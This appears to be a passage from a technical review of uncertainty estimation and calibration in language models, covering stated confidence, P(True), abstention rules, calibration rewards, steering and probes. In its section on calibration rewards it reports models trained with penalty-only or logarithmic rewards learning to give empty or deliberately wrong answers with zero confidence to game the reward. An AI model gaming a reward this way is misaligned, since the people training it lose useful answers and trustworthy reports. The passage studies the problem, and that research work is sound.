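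For the intrinsic kind, Hajji and colleagues used passages that lack the answer, contradict known facts or contradict themselves. All the sampling methods did poorly on these. On self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 with Qwen2.5-7B, slightly worse than guessing. They explain that such passages lead the model to produce consistent answers, so there is no variation to measure. Token-level scores did little better, with perplexity, mean token entropy and length-normalised entropy all between 0.50 and 0.51. A score that also used the network's attention weights, which determine how much each new token draws on earlier ones, reached 0.72 on the same questions. The model's internals therefore contained some sign of the problem that was almost absent from its output probabilities.

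## Asking the model how confident it is

A model may give the same wrong answer in every sample but rate it as doubtful when asked, in which case asking catches an error that sampling misses. The rating also applies to the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. But the model generates the rating too, and it depends heavily on how the model is asked.

### Four ways of asking

| Form | Typical prompt | What it measures |
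|---|---|---|
| Number | What is the capital of Australia? Give your best guess and a probability from 0 to 1 that it is right. | The probability that the model writes |
| Phrase | What is the capital of Australia? Give your best guess and pick one: almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely, almost no chance. | A level of certainty, which someone must convert to a number |
| Answer or pass | What is the capital of Australia? A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I abstain" 0.75. | Whether the model acts as if its chance of being right exceeds 75% |
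| P(True) | Question: What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Sydney. Is this answer (A) true or (B) false? It is: | The probability of the token for "(A)" |

Confidence stated as a number is the easiest to score, though it matters when the model is asked for it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked for the number either in the same reply as the answer or in a second turn, after the model had answered. To convert phrases such as "likely" to probabilities, they used either the values that 123 people had assigned to the phrases in a survey or how often the model was right when it used each phrase.

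Whether a model rates its confidence at all can depend on whether it is asked for a number or a phrase. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested both formats on 1,260 responses that six models gave about child-welfare cases. In 331 of them, the model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence category from a list. The reverse happened only four times.

The answer-or-pass form comes from a proposal by Kalai and colleagues that tests should state their scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and a pass earns t. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than t. The same threshold applies if a pass earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points when t is 0.75. Each reply shows only whether the model puts its chance of being right above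 t, and only if the model applies the rule.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), which measures a model's confidence from a token probability rather than from what the model writes. The model receives a proposed answer, and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "(A)", the option for "True", as the next token. A model may favour one letter regardless of the answer, so Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asks twice with the options swapped and takes the average.

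### The founding studies

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) taught GPT-3 to state its confidence by fine-tuning it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic.

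On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the stated numbers had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.341 for a constant confidence. The probability of the answer's tokens scored worse, at 0.374, because the model splits its probability among the right answers. On multiplication and division, the token probability scored best, at 0.104, while the stated numbers scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153).

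Lin and colleagues also checked whether the model had only learned that big numbers are hard, by comparing its stated confidence with a regression on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Stated confidence was clearly better on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177) but barely better on questions with several answers (0.290 against 0.297). The training had worked, but it's less clear that the model had learned anything about its own uncertainty beyond which types of question it tends to get wrong.

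Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters that had not been through chat training. Each model answered questions on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematics and programming, and the researchers then computed P(True) for its answers. P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% with no examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty worked examples. The examples improved AUROC less than they improved calibration.

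A model has trouble judging its own answers because it tends to rate them as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily judge answers written by smaller models. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgement of short answers, but helped less with programs and long solutions. P(True) then reflects disagreement among the samples as well as the model's judgement of a single answer.

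"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before seeing any answer. After a 52-billion-parameter model was trained on trivia, its P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. The training adjusted the whole network and an added output, so this P(IK) is closer to a probe than to a stated confidence.

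Most of this work used models trained only to predict text. Chat models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies people prefer. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on a few favoured answers, so the model's probabilities no longer match how often it is right. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this mismatch in their own chat model. Tian and colleagues tested whether asking a model to state its confidence as a number would work better than using its probabilities, in released chat models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2.

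They used trivia questions, science exam questions (SciQ) and the misconceptions of TruthfulQA. These are the expected calibration errors for ChatGPT:

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Number, in the same reply as the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number, in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
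| Numbers for four guesses, in one reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, with values from the survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, with values fitted to the model | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

The model's stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among its samples, especially when the model had to give four guesses. Similarly, psychologists have found that people become less overconfident after considering how they could be wrong. But asking for confidence in a second turn nearly doubled the error on trivia, and asking for step-by-step reasoning first didn't help.

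Asking for a stated confidence improved calibration more than ranking. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by progressively removing the least confident answers and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. When ChatGPT's confidence came from a number it stated instead of from agreement between its samples, this average rose from 0.869 to 0.879 on trivia and fell from 0.752 to 0.744 on science. For Claude 1 on trivia, it fell from 0.915 to 0.839.

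TruthfulQA was an exception. GPT-4's figure rose from 0.462 to 0.622, and it used noticeably less confident phrases on these questions than on trivia. Part of the rise may come from better answers, since this measure also increases with accuracy. Still, the results are some evidence that a model can express doubt about a misconception even when its samples agree. GPT-4 expressed too little doubt, however, and its calibration error on TruthfulQA was still 0.350.

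Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using harder tasks. They tested five models on eight datasets covering mathematics, logic, common sense, law and ethics. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. GPT-4 did best, with an average calibration error of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3 had a calibration error of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.513, so its stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

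Four other prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, a confidence in each step, several guesses, or a rating of the answer in a fresh conversation. None was best in every case. Asking for a rating in a fresh conversation helped GPT-4 most consistently, and asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

Better prompts sometimes improved calibration only because they improved the answers. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was therefore just 0.064, even though its stated confidence couldn't be used to tell wrong answers from right ones.

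The two 2023 studies are easier to reconcile if we consider calibration and ranking separately. On GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues found that asking for several guesses gave about the same calibration error as measuring agreement among five samples (0.178 against 0.187). But agreement was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.730 against 0.652. The difference was largest on GSM8K, where agreement had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.548 for a single confidence stated after reasoning.

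### Confidence and difficulty

The largest recent comparison is *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models. Five were reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

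The average hides large differences between models and tasks. This table gives stated confidence and accuracy, in per cent, for three of the eleven:

| Questions | GPT-4o: stated / right | o3: stated / right | Claude Sonnet 4: stated / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | 93 / 85 | 83 / 86 | 92 / 84 |
| Science exam questions | 92 / 97 | 83 / 98 | 92 / 97 |
| SAT reading passages | 79 / 93 | 76 / 98 | 83 / 99 |
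| Law-school logic puzzles | 86 / 36 | 82 / 97 | 71 / 45 |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 76 / 52 | 54 / 52 | 96 / 52 |
| Predicting age at death | 60 / 55 | 54 / 54 | 50 / 54 |

GPT-4o was 50 points overconfident on the logic puzzles and 14 points underconfident on the reading passages. Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and it also appears in people. It arises whenever confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was underconfident on most sets.

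Different sets of questions differ in much besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty alone. The model learns a person's sex and that they have lived to at least a certain age. It guesses the age at which they will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the correct probability:

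$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Here k is the guess, r the permitted error in years, a the age already reached and s the sex. S_i is the chance of surviving to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. When the permitted error was one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it was twenty years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

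Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as the chance of success does, and a slope of 1 means, roughly, that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. Claude Haiku 3, at 0.996, gave about the same confidence however hard the question was. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

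Reasoning models also gave finer-grained numbers on LifeEval. Multiples of 5% made up 91.4% of the chat models' confidences, against an average of 61.1% for the reasoning models, which ranged from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. This finer granularity seems specific to the task, since four of the five reasoning models gave multiples of 5% at least 99% of the time when judging supplied answers.

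Some models may have done well on LifeEval because they had memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check the models' written reasoning, and it found strong signs of this in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models that rounded least. This probably explains some of their precision, but it doesn't explain the whole advantage of reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 showed almost no signs of using the tables, and their slopes of 0.18 and 0.33 were still well below the chat models' average.

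Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen option for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated. The comparison puts token probabilities at a slight disadvantage, because the models reasoned before choosing an option. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, the probability of the token "C" is close to 1, even if the reasoning was weak.

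### The leading models of 2026

Stated confidence from newer models ranges from good to nearly useless. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some needed spatial reasoning or exact calculation, while others asked for a particular word from a well-known book or a fact that a model was unlikely to know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. A human volunteer with one minute per question and internet access scored 0.105.

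ffrench-Constant and colleagues take this as a sign that leading models can match a person's calibration. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, however, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly while the volunteer managed 70.5%. Stating a constant confidence equal to those accuracies would score 0.143 and 0.208. Gemini's stated confidence therefore improved on a constant by about 28%, and the volunteer's by about half. By this measure the person's confidence was a good deal more informative, perhaps because the volunteer knew when a web search had succeeded.

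GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

Overconfidence persists in later models. In September 2026, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on questions for AI agents but was right about 82% of the time. When the evidence was buried, 81% of the 118 answers it rated 90 or more were right, compared with only one of the five it rated between 60 and 89. The low ratings were informative but too rare to catch most of the errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and slightly overconfident when it was buried.

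*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, at least under its own prompts, the decisions of recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models agree better with their stated confidence than those of earlier models. This is an improvement in consistency, but not necessarily in accuracy.

A harder test is to have a model forecast whether it can solve open problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give each a probability of success. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.714, which is respectable given that the model had already left out problems it thought it would probably fail.

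### Answering or passing

Giving a model the option to abstain tests whether it follows a rule as much as how confident it is. Moon tested this with twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions when the prompt contained only the scoring rule. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

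Without the line, up to 40% of a model's decisions were inconsistent across thresholds. The model would pass on a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one, which no fixed degree of confidence would justify. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they scored 0.037. Poor estimates of their chances of being right therefore can't be the only reason they fail to pass at the right times.

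Larger models respond more to the confidence threshold, though not reliably. Moon reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than if they had abstained every time. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to rate their confidence silently and abstain if it fell below a threshold. With a prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

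Software can make the decision instead, by comparing the recalibrated P(True) with the threshold. Moon found that this beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.5 when the labelled answers used for recalibration came from the test questions. When those answers came from TriviaQA and the test was on PopQA, which covers more obscure facts, it did worse than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.75.

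### Whether a stated confidence is only more text

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that nobody should expect stated confidence to be calibrated. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, which shows how they express certainty but rarely records how often they are right. So when the model writes "90%", it is producing the sort of thing a person would write there. Vandeventer and colleagues conclude that calibration has to come from outside, and that larger models won't remove the problem.

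Much of the evidence fits this account. People also favour round numbers, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate this habit. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three small open reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of stated confidences were below 0.5, with high values common on wrong answers too. The effects of wording are also hard to reconcile with the view that the model reports a fixed internal estimate.

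The number may still carry information about correctness. The model's answers are also generated text, and many of them are right. It depends on whether something inside the model that relates to correctness affects the number it writes. An early hint came from Lin and colleagues, who replaced the confidence words in their training data with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam". The names worked very slightly better than words like "low" and "high". The model can't have learned from human writing that "sam" means a particular level of confidence in arithmetic, so it must have connected the names to some feature of the questions or its answers.

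*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models form an internal representation of confidence while answering, before they are asked for a rating. The model stores this representation at a position just after the answer and retrieves it when asked. The representation also explains differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not, so stated confidence reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were.

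A feature like this could still reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether this model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data, and each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's. General difficulty is still useful for finding errors, but it would miss the ones this model makes on questions that look easy.

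The claim that scale can't help looks too strong, since AUROC rose from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and reasoning models adjust to difficulty far better than chat models. The argument is most convincing for small models, whose stated confidence leaves out much of the information their internals contain about whether an answer is correct. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B for a percentage with each answer to 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave its highest confidence 97.7% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. On the same questions, the entropy of the first token reached 0.701, and linear probes on the hidden states reached 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token.

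## Training and steering models to state accurate confidence

Researchers have tried to close the gap between a model's stated confidence and the information in its hidden states by training models to write more accurate numbers and by altering the hidden states as the model writes its number. Most of the training work uses reinforcement learning, in which software samples several answers to each question, gives each a reward, and adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely.

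### Why rewarding correct answers isn't enough

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The model's stated confidence q doesn't affect this reward, so training doesn't push q to match the model's chance of being right. A wrong guess gets the same reward as "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the reward.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this reward. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ma and colleagues argue that this follows from the objective, because a model can earn the full reward by putting all its probability on one correct answer. But a model that spread its probability over several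 correct answers would earn the same reward, so their argument shows only that the objective allows this concentration.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

Let p be the true chance that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)\,q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

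The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average. This grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average if the model states 50% and 0 if it states 100%. An answer with an 80% chance earns 0.64 on average if the model states 80%.

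The reward needs both the correctness term and the confidence penalty. With the penalty alone, a model that accurately states its probability p of being correct loses p(1 − p) on average, and it can avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and trained it further with only the penalty. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

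A logarithmic penalty also makes honesty the best choice for any given answer, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than a good one. The reward is

$$R_{\log}=y+y\ln q+(1-y)\ln(1-q)$$

and an honest model, with q = p, expects

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\log}]=p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For p = 0.5, the honest answer earns an expected 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, less than the 0 + ln 1 = 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with q = 0. The honest answer earns more only when p is above about 0.65. A larger reward for correct answers lowers this threshold but can't remove it, because as p approaches zero the expected penalty shrinks more slowly than the expected reward for correctness.

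Damani and colleagues checked this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but the prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to answer −1 almost every time, and its calibration error and accuracy were both 0. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02.

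The logarithmic penalty did much less harm on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier penalty, and the model kept trying to answer. The difference may be because the game's prompt pointed out the invalid answer, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover the trick by itself.

### Results in and out of distribution

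Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its doubts and a confidence between 0 and 1. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

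| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, second model trained to rate answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
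| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training with the correctness reward alone, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, as it would for a model that states 100% confidence every time. RLCR reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA, with almost the same accuracy, and from 0.46 to 0.21 on the other sets, which Damani and colleagues concede is still high. Its ranking results on HotpotQA are less impressive, since the probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no calibration training, had a slightly higher AUROC.

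Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of doubts. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of analysis only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. The method helped some models less. With Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

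Researchers disagree about whether the calibration penalty reduces accuracy. The derivation implies that it shouldn't, since the answer most likely to be correct gets the highest expected reward. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration can still conflict during training. If confident answers tend to be correct, making correct answers more likely also raises average confidence, which an overconfident model needs to lower. Their proof doesn't account for higher accuracy also reducing overconfidence. Their method, DCPO, rewards the answer tokens and the confidence tokens separately, and its accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 4.3% higher than RLCR's.

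Other comparisons on Qwen3-8B give mixed results on whether RLCR lowers accuracy. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, measured 68.2% accuracy on mathematics with RLCR and 70.6% with the correctness reward. Wang and colleagues measured 65.3% with RLCR and 64.2% with the correctness reward. Any loss of accuracy is therefore probably small and seems to depend on the details of training.

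### Confidence values that the model rarely writes

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. As Wang and colleagues found, small reasoning models start with their confidence bunched at a few high values, even on wrong answers. They show why this is hard to unlearn. Suppose the model writes confidence value i with probability π_i, and this value earns u_i on average, while the model's overall average reward is J. The gradient for the value's logit η_i, the score that the model converts into a probability, is

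$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Brier rewards for the same answer differ by at most 1. If the model writes "0.3" once in a thousand answers, the gradient for "0.3" is therefore at most 0.001, even if 0.3 is exactly the right confidence.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model kept writing only a few different confidence values per question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

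CalibSFT is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a target of 0.8 and each incorrect one gets 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, the success rate, but the model also learns to rate correct answers higher.

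Wang and colleagues draw equal numbers of examples for each target confidence, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. They train the model to write the target confidence after both correct and incorrect answers, but to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is correct.

| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: AUROC | ECE | Other tasks: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
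| CalibSFT alone | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR alone | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

All training used mathematics problems, and the other tasks were mostly factual questions. CalibSFT also improved the average AUROC and calibration error of four other reinforcement learning methods. Used alone, it worsened the ranking on the other tasks but nearly halved the calibration error. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, but in the table, RLCR alone ends well above the untrained model.

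Fan and colleagues avoid the bunching by computing confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number. They reserve two tokens, H and L, and divide the probability of H by the combined probability of both. This value varies continuously, so they can train it directly by regression. On mathematics it gave 372 usable thresholds for deciding which answers to accept, compared with 15 for RLCR. Unlike stated confidence, however, the method requires access to token probabilities, as P(True) does.

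### Steering stated confidence towards an internal signal

Training may be difficult partly because the model computes its stated confidence from the wrong information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Miao and Ungar had each model answer every question 50 times to measure how often it was right, and separately asked it to rate its confidence without answering. They then fitted two linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, one to predict accuracy and the other to predict stated confidence.

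Both probes worked, and in Qwen2.5-7B the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model was right. But the two probes used directions nearly at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04 in every layer (1 would mean the same direction), which is about what two unrelated directions would give in a space of thousands of dimensions. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explanatory power.

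Confidence and accuracy are still partly related in the model's hidden states. Miao and Ungar also compared the average difference between high- and low-confidence hidden states with the average difference between high- and low-accuracy ones. The cosine similarity of the two differences reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar conclude that reasoning about the problem disrupts the model's confidence. This is doubtful, because their prompt asked for the rating first and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

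Miao and Ungar changed a model's stated confidence by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model writes. To get the vector, they prompted the model to be more or less cautious about the same questions, and took the average difference between its hidden states when it stated over 75% confidence and when it stated under 25%. Adding or subtracting this vector moved Mistral's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to as much as 99% or as little as 23%. A vector built from mathematics problems also worked on trivia.

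For each new question, the accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of being right, and a curve fitted on other questions gives the steering strength that should make the model state that confidence level. On mathematics, this reduced the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

These figures are averages over 50 ratings per question, which the model gave in a separate run from its answers. Because the ratings apply to the question, they can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. The steered rating also adds little to the probe's estimate, which anyone who can steer a model could show users directly. The result is more useful as evidence that these models fail to use information they already have about their accuracy.

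### Distilling repeated samples into one number

In a preregistered study, Cacioli tried to train a model to express the information from ten samples in a single stated confidence. He used Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of just 0.554 on trivia. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli set each question's target confidence by the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and fine-tuned the model to state that target after its most common answer.

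To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli also planned a filter that kept a question only if the model's most common answer was correct. The filter removed 893 questions, including all those with a target of 5%, and most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%. The model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question. AUROC fell to 0.509, and the registered rules required stopping.

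Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which he reports as an exploratory result. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 he got from the entropy of the first token. When he shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the model had learned more than the format. As with CalibSFT, the improvement depended on giving the model enough examples of low confidence.

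The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so its stated confidence was still far too extreme. Its accuracy on trivia also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers probably isn't the reason, because accuracy fell just as much with those answers filtered out. The experiment used one model and one training run, so it needs repeating.

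The targets are based on how many samples are correct, not how many agree, although Cacioli describes them as self-consistency. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its target is 5%, whereas agreement alone would suggest high confidence. The training therefore needs reference answers, but it can teach a model to state lower confidence in some of its confident errors.

### Ranking and new tasks

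Calibration is easier to improve than ranking because a model can reduce its calibration error just by stating its average accuracy. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent to state, at every step of a simulated household task, its chance of eventually succeeding. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but AUROC, which measures ranking, rose by only 0.05 to 0.10 over the first three steps. The agent learned to recognise tasks it would fail but had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

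Fan and colleagues' results also suggest that calibration training adds little to a model's ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. They averaged over the confidence values each model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the single value it wrote. On mathematics, this raised the AUROC of the correctness-trained model from 0.775 to 0.864, slightly above the 0.852 that RLCR reached by the same method. The correctness-trained model could already rank its answers well, but much of this ability did not show in the single value it wrote.

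Evidence on transfer to new tasks is mixed. In Fan and colleagues' tests, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.170 on mathematics after training on code, almost as good as the 0.159 it reached after training on mathematics. But after training on mathematics, its error on code was 0.228, about three times the 0.075 it reached after training on code. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence information learned from hidden states did not transfer reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

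*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained only on mathematics became much better calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and rivalled Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the model answered very few of these questions correctly, and when nearly every answer is wrong, a model can get a low calibration error by giving low confidence to everything. In tests for *CALIBER*, where models answered about 5% of SimpleQA correctly, the method with the lower calibration error had the worse AUROC, meaning its confidence scores were worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

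Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for poor transfer. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, using an added linear output instead of a written number. On arithmetic, where the test questions resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated with its accuracy at 0.99. On medical topics absent from training, they correlated with accuracy at 0.81, but with how strongly the model favoured one option at 0.94.

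On those medical topics, the predictions never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options. The model did worse than that on many questions because it consistently chose the same wrong option, and it often predicted high accuracy on them. Yax and colleagues found that models learn to track their own consistency early in training, and their accuracy only later and only on questions like those in the training data. On unfamiliar topics, trained confidence therefore tends to miss the same confident errors that entropy misses.

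## Linear probes and the truthfulness direction

A model's hidden states often contain more information about whether its answer is correct than its stated confidence does, and a probe uses that information directly. Researchers call a direction in the space of hidden states a truthfulness direction if it separates true statements from false ones, or correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Building a probe

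Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a fairly standard recipe:

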